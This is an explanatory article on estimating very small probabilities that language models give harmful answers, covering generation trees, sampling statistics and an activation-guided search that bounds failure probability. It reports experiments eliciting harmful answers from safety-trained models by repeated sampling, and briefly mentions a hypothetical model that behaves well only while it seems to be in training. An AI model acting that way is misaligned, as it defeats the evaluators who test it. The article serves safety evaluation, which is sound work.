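# Estimating very small failure probabilities in language models by searching the tree of possible responses

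## Text generation as a tree, and the probability of failure

A large language model writes its answer one small piece of text at a time. It normally draws each piece at random from probabilities that it recomputes at every step, so the same prompt can produce a harmless answer one time and a harmful one another time. The *failure probability*, written p, is the total probability of all harmful answers to a given prompt. In a model trained to refuse dangerous requests, p may be one in a million or far less. Repeated sampling cannot measure p when it is too small. But anyone with the model's weights can compute the probability of any particular answer, and researchers have begun to use this to estimate or bound p. Some search the tree of possible answers for harmful branches, while others sample from an altered model and correct for the alteration.

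### Tokens, paths and p

The pieces of text, called *tokens*, are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) puts its size at about 150,000 for modern models, and Google DeepMind lists 262,000 for its Gemma 4 family. One run of the model, a *forward pass*, takes the prompt and the tokens written so far and returns the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The program draws one token from this distribution, appends it and runs the model again. It stops when it draws a special end-of-text token or when the response reaches a length cap set by the operator.

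The possible responses to a prompt form a tree, called the *generation tree*. The root is the empty response, each step down adds one token, and each leaf is a complete response. A forward pass at a node gives the probabilities of all the branches that leave it, but no information about what lies further down. Researchers usually measure the compute a method uses in forward passes, because that number does not depend on the hardware. Sampling one response of n tokens takes n forward passes.

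The probability of a whole response follows from the chain rule. Write x for the prompt and t₁, t₂, …, tₙ for the tokens of the response. Then the *path probability* is

P(t₁ … tₙ | x) = P(t₁ | x) × P(t₂ | x, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | x, t₁ … tₙ₋₁).

The probability of a path is exactly the product of its next-token probabilities, because the forward pass at each point returns the probability of a token given everything before it. For example, three tokens with next-token probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 have a path probability of 0.01.

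Every factor is at most 1, so path probability never increases down the tree. The next-token probabilities at a node add up to 1, so the path probabilities of its children add up to the node's own. By applying this repeatedly, Wadhwa and colleagues prove that the total probability of the complete responses below any partial response equals that partial response's path probability. The proof requires generation to end with probability one, which a length cap ensures. An evaluator therefore knows the total probability of the responses below a node before generating any of them.

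To define p, let J(y) be 1 if a *judge* (a rule, a classifier or a person) marks the complete response y as a failure, and 0 if not. Then

p = Σ P(y | x) × J(y),

where the sum runs over all complete responses y. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, define p in this way. Wadhwa and colleagues work with the complement, the probability that a response is acceptable, which is 1 − p.

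In a toy tree that illustrates the sum, each response is two tokens long. The first token is A, B or C, and the second is either a failure or a non-failure.

| First token | Its probability | Chance that the second token is a failure | Failing mass | Share of p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.00001 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.9% |
| B | 0.0099 | 0.001 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.9% |
| C | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 80.2% |
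| All | 1 | | p = 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ | 100% |

About one response in 10,000 fails. The branch that accounts for 99% of ordinary use contributes a tenth of the total failure probability, and four fifths of that total comes from responses that begin with C, which the model almost never produces as a first token. A forward pass at the root gives C's probability, 0.0001, but learning that most of what follows C is harmful takes a second pass, at C itself. Four passes (at the root, A, B and C) give p exactly.

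### Decoding settings change the tree

Few deployed systems sample from the model's raw probabilities. Operators adjust them first, and p depends on the adjustment.

The most common adjustment is *temperature*. The model computes a score zᵢ for each token i, and at temperature T the probability of that token is exp(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 the distribution is unchanged. A lower temperature shifts probability towards the tokens that were already likely. For example, T = 0.5 squares the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities. In the toy tree, A is 9,900 times as likely as C at temperature 1 and 98 million times as likely at 0.5. If each first token has one failing and one harmless successor, p drops from 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ to about 9.8 × 10⁻⁹. As T approaches zero, the model always picks the most likely token (*greedy decoding*), so the tree shrinks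 to a single path and p can only be 0 or 1.

Truncation removes unlikely tokens. *Top-k* sampling keeps the k likeliest tokens at each step and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced *top-p* or nucleus sampling to improve the quality of generated text. It keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold. (This threshold is unrelated to the failure probability p.) At each step, tens of thousands of tokens have small probabilities that the model estimates poorly, and together those tokens come up often enough to make the text incoherent. The top-p set grows and shrinks with the context, so it works better than a fixed k when hundreds of continuations are reasonable in some contexts and only one or two in others.

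Truncation can greatly reduce p when failures are rare. In the toy tree, top-k with k = 2 removes C and reduces p to about a fifth of its original value. Top-p with a threshold of 0.95 keeps only A and then only the harmless token after A, so p is exactly zero. But truncation does not always reduce p, because rescaling raises the probability of every remaining token, including any harmful ones.

Real settings combine these adjustments. NVIDIA's page for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large model from Alibaba, recommends a temperature of 0.6, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 20. With some commercial models, the caller can't choose these settings. Claude 5 Sonnet ignores all three parameters, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. An estimate of p therefore applies only to one combination of model, prompt, judge, length cap and decoding settings. Wadhwa and colleagues, for example,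 compute their limits for raw sampling at temperature 1 and state that the results do not cover other settings.

### Why nobody can add up all the leaves

There are too many leaves to compute p by visiting each one, asking the judge whether it is a failure, and adding up the probabilities of the failures. With a vocabulary of V tokens and responses of L tokens, the tree has on the order of V^L leaves. For V = 150,000 and L = 20, that is about 3 × 10¹⁰³. Nazeri and colleagues cap responses at 128 tokens, which is only a paragraph or so of text, and at that length the number of leaves has more than 660 digits.

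Truncation makes the tree smaller, but still too large to search exhaustively. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, point out that even top-k sampling with k = 10 leaves 10²⁰ possible responses of 20 tokens. A machine that checked a billion of them every second would need about 3,000 years. Any workable method must therefore leave most of the tree unvisited, and the methods differ in which part they visit and in what can be concluded about the rest.

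### The judge, and failures that later tokens cannot undo

Judges range from simple to elaborate. To judge responses to a request for the ingredients of an explosive, Nazeri and colleagues used a short list of forbidden terms and counted any response containing one as a failure. Others use a program that scans code for insecure patterns, a trained classifier, a second language model or a human moderator. Wadhwa and colleagues require only that the judge be deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same response the same verdict. They concede that harmfulness has no complete formal definition, so any guarantee about p holds only relative to the chosen judge.

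The choice can change p a good deal. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use a classifier that gives each response one of five scores between 0 and 1, and they count 0.75 or more as harmful. A different threshold would give a different p for the same model. The judge's mistakes also distort the estimate more as p shrinks. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000, and the true rate of harm is one in a million, nearly everything it flags is a false alarm.

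Under some judges, a failure is *irreversible*, meaning that every continuation of a failing partial response also fails. A judge that checks for forbidden terms works this way, because a term that has appeared stays in the response. Nazeri and colleagues build this property into their definition of harm and compare it with safety rules in the formal verification of machines, where a robot that has hit an obstacle has broken the rule whatever it does next. Irreversibility makes the tree much easier to handle, because a search that reaches a failing partial response can add its path probability to the running total without exploring its continuations.

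With some judges, a response that fails partway through can still pass once it is complete. In a program, for example, a later line may make an earlier dangerous line safe. Wadhwa and colleagues assume that the insecure patterns in their code test persist. For toxic language, they ensure that failures persist by defining a response as failed if the classifier scores it, or any opening portion of it, at 0.5 or higher. If a judge lacks this property, the search has to follow each path to its end before applying the judge.

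Because failures are irreversible, raising the length cap can add failures but cannot remove any, so p can only stay the same or grow. The 32-token cap in those two tests leaves out any harm that would have appeared after that point.

### Why a probability of one in a million matters

Angell and colleagues calculate that a service answering a million queries a day, each with a failure probability p of 10⁻⁶, will produce one failure a day on average. The chance of at least one failure on any given day is about 63%. The largest services handle billions of queries a day, and a billion queries with the same p would produce a thousand failures on average. Most queries are innocuous and presumably have a much smaller p, so the calculation illustrates the effect of scale rather than forecasting harm. But a user who wants a harmful answer can ask the same question repeatedly, and then only the p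 of that prompt matters.

Their experiments suggest that such prompts are common. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, none disguised to get around a refusal. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. These models are small, and the percentages may not hold for larger ones. The experiment does show that a single refusal is weak evidence that p is negligible. The number of samples that would be enough can be worked out from the theory of plain sampling.

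### Random prompts and random responses

Both the prompt a model receives and the response it generates can be random. If D(x) is the probability of prompt x in some population of prompts, and p(x) is the failure probability for that prompt, the overall failure rate is the sum of D(x) × p(x) over all prompts.

Work on very small probabilities in language models began with the first of these. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, asked how to estimate the probability that a model's output has some yes-or-no property when the inputs come from a formally specified distribution and the probability is too small for random sampling. They called the task *low probability estimation*. In symbols, given a model M, an input distribution D and a test C, the aim is to estimate

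Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D.

In their experiments M produced a single token at temperature 0, so it was deterministic. Each p(x) was therefore either 0 or 1, and only the prompt was random. Each prompt was a string of independently drawn tokens, such as random hexadecimal characters or random English words, and the test was whether the model's next token was a particular target. The models had one, two or four layers, and the target probabilities were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

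The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives another reason, besides the volume of use, to care about such small probabilities. An event that is extremely rare in training may become common in deployment if the inputs change, whether by accident or because an adversary picks them. The extreme case is a model that behaves well only while it appears to be in training. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

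The Center acknowledges that the set-up is far from practice. An operator worried about one particular token could block it with a filter, and the behaviours that cause real concern probably unfold over long stretches of text. Nazeri and colleagues add that varying only the prompt leaves out the randomness in the model's responses.

That second source is the subject here. The prompt stays fixed, so D puts all its weight on it, and p is the total probability of the failing leaves of one generation tree. Wu and Hilton could write down the probability of any prompt without running the model, but with a fixed prompt the evaluator has to run the model to learn the distribution over responses, and each forward pass uncovers one more node of the tree. A result for one prompt may not hold for similar prompts. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model,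 could shift p by several orders of magnitude.

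## Plain sampling and its limits

The simplest way to estimate p is to sample responses as the model normally would and count the share that fail. This is *plain Monte Carlo*. If N is the number of sampled responses and y₁, y₂, …, y_N are the responses themselves, the estimate is

p̂ = (J(y₁) + J(y₂) + … + J(y_N)) / N.

Beck and Zuev (2015) derive this estimate's main properties in *Rare Event Simulation*, a review for engineers who study failures of very reliable structures. Each sampled response is y with probability P(y | x), so J(yᵢ) is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and its mean is p. The average of N such terms also has mean p, so the estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions of the N-sample procedure.

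The average over all runs is correct, but when p is one in a million and N is 10,000, no single run gives an estimate close to p. About 99% of runs contain no failures and give an estimate of zero. Nearly all the others contain exactly one failure and give 10⁻⁴, which is a hundred times too high.

### How many samples a given accuracy takes

J takes only the values 0 and 1, so J² = J, and the variance of a single J(yᵢ) is p − p² = p(1 − p). The responses are independent, so the variance of their average is p(1 − p)/N, and its square root is the standard error. Dividing the standard error by p gives the *relative error*:

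r = √((1 − p) / (Np)).

Solving for N gives the number of samples needed for a chosen relative error:

N = (1 − p) / (r²p).

When p is small, the relative error r is close to 1/√(Np), where Np is the expected number of failures in the sample. Accuracy therefore depends almost entirely on how many failures the sample contains. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures and 1% requires about 10,000, however rare failures are. If p falls by a factor of ten, collecting the same number of failures takes ten times as many responses.

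In the toy tree, the failure probability p is 9.98 × 10⁻⁵, so 10,000 samples contain about one failure on average, and estimating p with a relative error of 10% takes about 1.0 million samples. If p were 10⁻⁶, the same relative error would take 100 million samples. At 100 tokens per response, that is ten billion forward passes for one prompt.

The error has to be relative to p because a fixed margin that suits one value of p is useless for another. In *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, McGrath and Burke (2021) give an example where p is 0.001 and the analyst asks for a margin of plus or minus 0.04. The standard formula gives a sample size of three. Three samples almost never include a failure, so the textbook interval is usually just the point zero, and it contains the true value only 0.3% of the time. McGrath and Burke recommend a margin between 10% and 50% of p. Their margins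 are 1.96 standard errors wide on each side, for 95% confidence, so they require about 3.8 times as many samples as a relative error of the same size measured as one standard error. For p = 10⁻⁴, a 10% margin takes 3.8 million samples and a 40% margin takes 240,000.

The formula is hard to use in practice because N depends on the unknown p. McGrath and Burke suggest starting from experience, since a manufacturer may know that defects are closer to one in 10,000 than to one in 1,000. Evaluators of language models seldom have such a starting point, because p can differ so much between similar prompts. They can instead estimate the relative error after sampling as roughly 1/√k, where k is the number of failures observed, provided they observed at least one.

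### Seeing one failure and measuring p

It takes far fewer samples to see a failure than to measure how often failures happen. The chance that N responses contain no failure is (1 − p)^N. To keep that chance below δ, the evaluator needs

N ≥ ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − p)),

which for small p is about ln(1/δ)/p. With δ = 5%, the numerator is almost exactly 3. In the toy tree, about 30,000 samples give a 95% chance of at least one failure, compared with 1.0 million for a relative error of 10%. The ratio between the two is about 33 for any small p.

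In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) studied how likely a model is to reproduce a passage of its training data almost word for word. They calculated that detecting a probability of 0.01 takes about 300 samples, and reliably measuring a probability of 0.001 takes about 100,000. They also tracked the estimate for one passage of *The Great Gatsby* under Llama 2 7B, where the true probability was around 0.01. After 30 samples, the 95% interval still ran from zero to more than 0.10, and the estimate settled only after thousands of samples.

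The same arithmetic applies when both the prompts and the responses vary. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates how often a model misbehaves in conversations that resemble real use. Its estimates become imprecise once the misbehaviour is rare enough.

### What a run without failures establishes

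For very small p, the most likely estimate is zero. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) treats this as a substantial error, even though p is small, because the estimate is off by the whole of p. When no failures are observed, the estimated standard error is also zero, so the textbook interval (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) wrongly implies that p is certainly zero.

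The *Clopper-Pearson interval* avoids this by using exact binomial probabilities. Let k be the number of failures among N responses, and let a be the allowed chance of error, which is 0.05 for a 95% interval. The upper limit is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have probability a/2, and the lower limit is the value at which k or more would. Over repeated use, the interval contains the true p at least a fraction 1 − a of the time, whatever N and p are.

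With no failures, the lower limit is zero. The only way to get zero or fewer failures is for all N responses to pass, so the upper limit U satisfies (1 − U)^N = a/2, which gives

U = 1 − (a/2)^(1/N).

For 10,000 clean responses and 95% confidence, the upper limit U is about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴. This is nearly four times the toy tree's true p of 10⁻⁴, at which 37% of runs of this length are clean. The result does not rule out a p of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁸ or exactly zero. Lowering U to 10⁻⁶ would take 3.7 million clean responses.

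Doctors use a simpler version. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons who reported no complications that the risk could still be as high as three divided by the number of patients, provided there were more than 30. For 10,000 responses, this gives 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ instead of the two-sided interval's 3.7 × 10⁻⁴, because the rule approximates a one-sided limit. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the exact one-sided limit, 1 − a^(1/N), which puts the whole allowance for error at the upper end. The two-sided interval puts half of it at the lower end, even though a lower limit of zero cannot be wrong. An evaluator who wants only an upper limit can use the one-sided version, but should choose it before looking at the results.

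The table applies these formulas to the toy tree. The last column shows the two-sided 95% interval when the number of failures equals its expected value rounded to the nearest whole number.

| Responses | Expected failures | Relative error | Chance of no failure | Clopper-Pearson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 317% | 90% | 0 to 3.7 × 10⁻³ |
| 10,000 | 1 | 100% | 37% | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
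| 100,000 | 10 | 32% | 0.005% | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10% | negligible | 8.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |

If one of 10,000 sampled responses is a failure, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure probability p is about 220 times the lower limit. The evaluator then knows that p is not zero, but knows little about its size.

Nazeri and colleagues computed these intervals as they sampled a language model's responses to the same prompt at two temperatures. At 0.7 they saw no harmful response, so the lower limit stayed at zero. At 1.0 they saw four, and the limits jumped each time. More sampling therefore does not always tighten the interval, although both limits approach p in the long run. They object to using the method for rare failures because the lower limit stays at zero until a failure appears, and because both limits hold only with the chosen confidence.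 Neither limit is a *sound bound*, meaning one that is certain to hold for the stated model, decoding settings and judge.

The first objection is more serious in practice, because raising confidence from 95% to 99.9% only roughly doubles the number of clean responses needed for the same upper limit. A lower limit above zero requires at least one failure, and the average number of responses needed to find one grows in proportion to 1/p.

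### Ten thousand answers to each request

Angell and colleagues compared greedy decoding with 10,000 samples per request at temperature 1 on five models, drawing more than 15 million responses in total. The 313 requests and the classifier that judged the responses both come from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark. The table gives, for each model, the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

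| Model | Greedy decoding | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The comparison changes both the number of answers and the temperature. Some of the increase may come from the temperature, since a greedy answer is not a typical draw at temperature 1. But the share kept rising for every model as the number of samples grew with the temperature held fixed.

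The ranking of the models also changed. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied under greedy decoding. After 100 samples on a subset of 100 requests, Llama looked safer, giving harmful answers to 11% of the requests compared with 17% for Qwen. After 10,000 samples on the full set, Llama was worse by ten percentage points. A single greedy answer per request is a poor basis for a ranking because the counts are so small. Of 313 requests, 0.3% is one request and 1.6% is five.

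The reversal occurs because the share depends on both how often each request fails and how many samples are drawn. If request i has failure probability pᵢ, the chance that it produces at least one harmful answer in m samples is 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^m. With 100 samples, that chance is 63% for a request with pᵢ = 0.01 and only 1% for one with pᵢ = 10⁻⁴. With 10,000 samples, the first is practically certain to show a failure and the second has a 63% chance. A short test therefore mostly counts requests that fail fairly often, while a long test also picks up those that fail rarely. Qwen appears to have had more requests that fail fairly often, and Llama many more that fail rarely. Neither model is safer in every respect, and which one is preferable depends on how often users will repeat a request.

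These shares count detections, and each request's probability of a harmful answer remains poorly known. A request with ten harmful answers in 10,000 has an estimated p of 10⁻³, with a 95% interval from 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are even less reliable for the rarest failures. A single false alarm from the judge would also add a request to the total.

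Olmo-3-7B produced no harmful answers to 82% of the requests. For each of these requests taken separately, the upper limit on p is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴. With hundreds of such limits, some may well be wrong. To be 95% confident that all 313 limits hold at once, an evaluator can divide a by 313, which raises the limit for a request with no harmful answers to 9.4 × 10⁻⁴.

Few safety tests draw anywhere near 10,000 samples per request. Angell and colleagues note that tests of attempts to get around a refusal often draw one answer per prompt, and that other evaluations draw hundreds. If 300 answers contain no failures, the upper limit on the failure probability is still about 1.2%. Drawing 10,000 samples for every request is too expensive for routine use, so they use these results mainly to check a cheaper method, which samples from a less safe version of the model and corrects for the difference.

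### Where sampling is strong

Plain sampling needs only the text of the responses and a judge. It works on a commercial model whose owner reveals neither weights nor token probabilities, as long as the evaluator can send the same prompt many times. The judge can evaluate complete responses, so the method works whether or not later text can reverse a failure. The responses are independent, so a thousand machines can share the work with almost no coordination.

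The number of samples needed does not depend on the size of the tree either. Beck and Zuev regard it as the method's main strength that its accuracy does not depend on the number of dimensions or the shape of the set of failures. For a language model, a larger vocabulary or a higher length cap leaves the formula for N unchanged, although longer responses take more compute to generate. The estimate is just as accurate when harmful responses are scattered across millions of unrelated branches as when they all lie below one node.

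Sampling also gives an upper limit on p. If a random sample contains no harmful responses, it limits p over the whole tree, at the chosen level of confidence. A search that finds harmful branches proves that p is at least their total probability, but to give an upper limit it must also account for the branches it has not visited.

Cooper and colleagues say the weakness of plain sampling is that it explores blindly. In the toy tree, only about one response in 10,000 reaches branch C, where most of the failure probability lies. Plain sampling also doesn't use the path probabilities, even when the evaluator can compute them. Four well-chosen forward passes give p exactly on this tree, but plain sampling needs about two million to estimate it with a relative error of 10%.

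## Searching first where the model's internal state looks harmful

Nazeri and colleagues search for failures instead of waiting for one to turn up by chance. Their program explores the generation tree from the root, passes each partial response to the judge, and adds up the path probabilities of those that fail. The total is a sound lower bound on p, and a single failing branch makes it positive, however improbable that branch is.

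The tree is too large to explore in an arbitrary order, so the program needs a *guide*, a score that determines which partial responses it explores first. Nazeri and colleagues compute this score from the path probability and from how closely the model's *activations* resemble those that harmful text produces. Activations are the many thousands of intermediate numbers that a forward pass computes before it produces the next-token probabilities.

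### A direction for harmful text

A language model is a stack of layers (Llama-3.1-8B has 32). For each token, the model keeps a vector of several thousand numbers, and every layer adds its result to that vector. Researchers call the running total the *residual stream*.

Nazeri and colleagues collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to the prompt under test, which they sample from an unrestricted language model. They take the residual stream for each response and average it within each group. If μ_h is the harmful average and μ_g the harmless one, the harmful direction is

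v = (μ_h − μ_g) / |μ_h − μ_g|.

The *cosine similarity* between v and the residual stream of a new partial response is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

This technique is called *difference in means*. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) traces it to Marks and Tegmark (2023), and credits Arditi and colleagues (2024) with showing that a single direction controls whether a model refuses. Researchers usually compute a direction at each layer from harmful and harmless prompts, then keep the direction that best separates the two. Nazeri and colleagues use responses instead of prompts and add up the similarities over all layers. Their formulas don't show whether each layer has its own v.

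There is good evidence that unfinished responses contain usable signs of harm. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes a trained monitor that reads a response as it is generated. The monitor detected about half of the harmful responses within the first 10% of their tokens and over 80% within the first 30%. Guiding a search for rare failures is harder, because the guide must rank openings that may still read like the start of a refusal.

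The direction v may also partly measure whether the model is refusing, because many harmless responses to a dangerous request are presumably refusals. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found separate directions for harmful content and for refusal in the open-weight model GPT-OSS, with a cosine similarity of only 0.16. It also compared four models and found that refusal tracked harm specifically in only two. A direction that guides the search well in one model family may therefore guide it badly in another.

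### How the guide ranks partial responses

For a partial response y, the score is

f(y) = (b / len(y) + c₁(y) + c₂(y) + … + cₙ(y)) × P(y | x),

where cₗ(y) is the cosine similarity after layer l, n is the number of layers, len(y) is the number of tokens in y, and b is a positive constant. The term with b gives short responses a bonus, so that the search can still explore branches whose similarities are negative at first. Nazeri and colleagues describe the score in words as involving a geometric mean, but the formula they print is a plain product.

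An ideal guide would score each node y by the failing mass below it, P(y | x) × h(y), where h(y) is the chance that the model ends in failure if it continues from y. The search could then go straight to the node with the highest score. In the toy tree that node is C, because most of the failing mass lies below it. The printed formula has the same form, with the expression in brackets in place of h(y).

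The bracket varies too little to outweigh the differences in path probability. In the toy tree, h is 80,000 times as large at C as at A, which more than makes up for A being 9,900 times as likely. But a cosine similarity is at most 1, so with 32 layers and b = 1, the bracket can't exceed 33 after one token, and C scores at most 0.0033. If the similarities at A sum to about zero, and those at B do too, A scores 0.99 and B scores 0.0099. The search then expands A, B and C in that order, as it would if it used path probability alone.

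Measurements on Llama-3.1-8B suggest realistic values, although they come from prompts rather than responses and use a direction learned separately for each layer. For harmful prompts, *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) found similarities near zero in roughly the first eight layers, rising steadily to 0.4 or more in the last ones. For benign prompts, the average stayed near zero throughout. Summed over 32 layers, the similarities come to roughly 5 for harmful text and 0 for benign text. After one token, with b = 1, the brackets would be about 6 for harmful text and 1 for benign text. That difference can change the order of two nodes only if their path probabilities are within a factor of six of each other.

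The activations matter more further down the tree. After 20 tokens the bonus has shrunk to 0.05, so a branch with slightly negative similarities gets a negative score. The search then explores every branch with a positive score before that one, even if the positive-scoring branches are very improbable. The guide can therefore lead the search to rare branches that it would reach much later using probability alone.

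Negative scores can make the search prefer less likely leaves. If every remaining leaf has a bracket of −1, a leaf with a path probability of 0.1 scores −0.1 and one with a path probability of 10⁻⁶ scores −10⁻⁶, so the search picks the less likely one. A larger b makes this rarer, but it also brings the search order closer to ordering by path probability.

### The two phases of the search

The program splits its budget in half. In the search phase, it repeatedly selects the leaf with the highest score and runs the model to get the next-token probabilities. It then creates a child for each of the K most probable tokens, where K is 10 or 20 in the experiments. If the judge marks a child as a failure, the program adds the child's path probability to the running total and does not expand that child. Otherwise, it scores the child and adds it to the tree as a new leaf.

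The program uses the second half of the budget to complete promising openings from the search phase, since an opening adds nothing to the total until it reaches a failure. It again takes the leaf with the highest score, but now extends it greedily, adding the most probable token each time. It stops when the response fails or reaches the length cap of 128 tokens. If the response fails, the program adds its path probability to the total.

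The greedy phase can finish very few leaves. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the search phase makes 500 expansions, and at K = 10 it can end with about 4,500 leaves. The remaining 500 tokens can extend only four or five of them to full length, or more if failures come early.

The budget also understates the computation required. The program counts one token for each expansion, but scoring a child requires its activations, which take a forward pass to compute. As Wadhwa and colleagues point out, each expansion therefore runs the model on up to K children. At K = 10, the 500 expansions can take about 5,000 forward passes. Preparing the harmful direction takes further computation and requires a model that will write 64 harmful responses to the prompt.

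Suppose the search expands the root of the toy tree and then C. It finds a failing branch with a path probability of 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ and a harmless one with 2.0 × 10⁻⁵. The lower bound on p is 8.0 × 10⁻⁵, about 80% of the true value. The *unresolved mass*, the total probability of branches the search has not yet classified, is 0.9999 and comes from A and B. All of it could still be harmful, so the upper bound is 0.99998. Nazeri and colleagues report only the lower bound.

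The scoring passes at A, B and C also return the next-token probabilities at those nodes. These three passes and the one at the root are the same four that give p exactly. A program that kept these probabilities could apply the judge one level deeper without running the model again, but the printed algorithm waits to do this until it selects a node.

### Why a poor guide cannot make the bound wrong

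Let S be the set of failing partial responses that the program has found. Their path probabilities add up to at most p. The proof has three steps.

1. Take any y in S. Failures are irreversible under the judge, so every complete response that begins with y is a failure. Their total probability is P(y | x), as Wadhwa and colleagues proved.

2. No complete response lies below two members of S. That could happen only if one member were the opening of another, and the program never explores below a failing node. The branches are disjoint, so their sum counts nothing twice.

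3. The sum over S is therefore the total probability of some of the failing complete responses. Since p is the total probability of all of them, the sum cannot exceed p.

The bound is valid whatever guide is used, even one that assigns scores at random, because the proof does not depend on the guide. The guide determines which failing branches enter S and how soon, so a poor guide gives a low bound. The bound never falls as the search continues, because each new failing branch adds a positive amount.

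### Two details that affect soundness

The proof requires the path probabilities to come from the same distribution as p, but top-K truncation makes it less clear which distribution that is. Ordinary top-K decoding divides the probabilities it keeps by their sum. Nazeri and colleagues' algorithm passes the temperature and K to the model, receives a "next-token distribution", and creates a child for every token whose probability is above zero. They do not mention the division, but the program most likely does it, because the truncated probabilities would otherwise add up to less than 1. The reported bounds would then apply to the model under top-K decoding at the stated temperature, but not necessarily to its full distribution at that temperature.

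If the top ten tokens hold 90% of the probability at every step, the division makes a 20-token path 8.2 times as probable. Summing the original path probabilities instead would give a lower bound on p both with and without truncation, because a path's original probability is never higher than its rescaled one.

The printed algorithm for the greedy phase is missing a step. After a leaf fails, the program adds its path probability to the total and leaves the inner loop, but it never removes the leaf from the tree or changes its score. The program would then select the same leaf again, add one more token, find that the longer response also fails, and count it a second time, so the total could exceed p. If a leaf reached 128 tokens without failing, the program would keep selecting it without using any budget and would never stop.

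A correct program must therefore remove each leaf once it is finished. The code used for the experiments presumably does this, since the experiments did finish. Even if it counted some failures repeatedly, it could count a response of at most 128 tokens no more than 128 times. That would be an error of about two orders of magnitude, while the reported bounds span more than thirty orders of magnitude. Neither printed algorithm treats the end-of-text token separately either. The program must treat a response as finished when it reaches that token, because the model would never produce any text added after it.

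### Seven experiments with a thousand tokens each

Nazeri and colleagues ran seven experiments on three models: Microsoft's Phi-4, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each experiment used one prompt, five temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0 and two values of K, which makes 70 settings. For each setting they generated 1,000 tokens by search and 1,000 by plain sampling.

The judges were lists of forbidden terms. The list for the explosive had three chemical names, and the list for breaking into a Wi-Fi network had the names of three software tools. Experiment VI, on robbing a bank, used everyday words such as "fire" and "tunnel". The description of Experiment IV does not specify a judge.

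The table gives the search's lower bounds at the lowest and highest temperatures, with the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval from sampling in the last column.

| Experiment and model | Request | Search: T = 0.2, K = 10 | Search: T = 1.0, K = 10 | Search: T = 1.0, K = 20 | Sampling: T = 1.0, K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, Phi-4 | Ingredients of an explosive | 0 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0 to 0.264 |
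| II, Llama-3.2-3B | Ingredients of an explosive | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 to 0.052 |
| III, Llama-3.2-3B | Software for breaking into Wi-Fi | 3.6 × 10⁻²⁸ | 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 to 0.092 |
| IV, Llama-3.2-3B | Ways to rob a bank | 5.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 to 0.102 |
| V, Llama-3.1-8B | Ingredients of an explosive | 8.0 × 10⁻⁴⁰ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 to 0.064 |
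| VI, Llama-3.1-8B | Ways to rob a bank | 3.0 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 8.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.024 to 0.207 |
| VII, Llama-3.1-8B | Software for breaking into Wi-Fi | 1.9 × 10⁻³⁷ | 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.006 to 0.161 |

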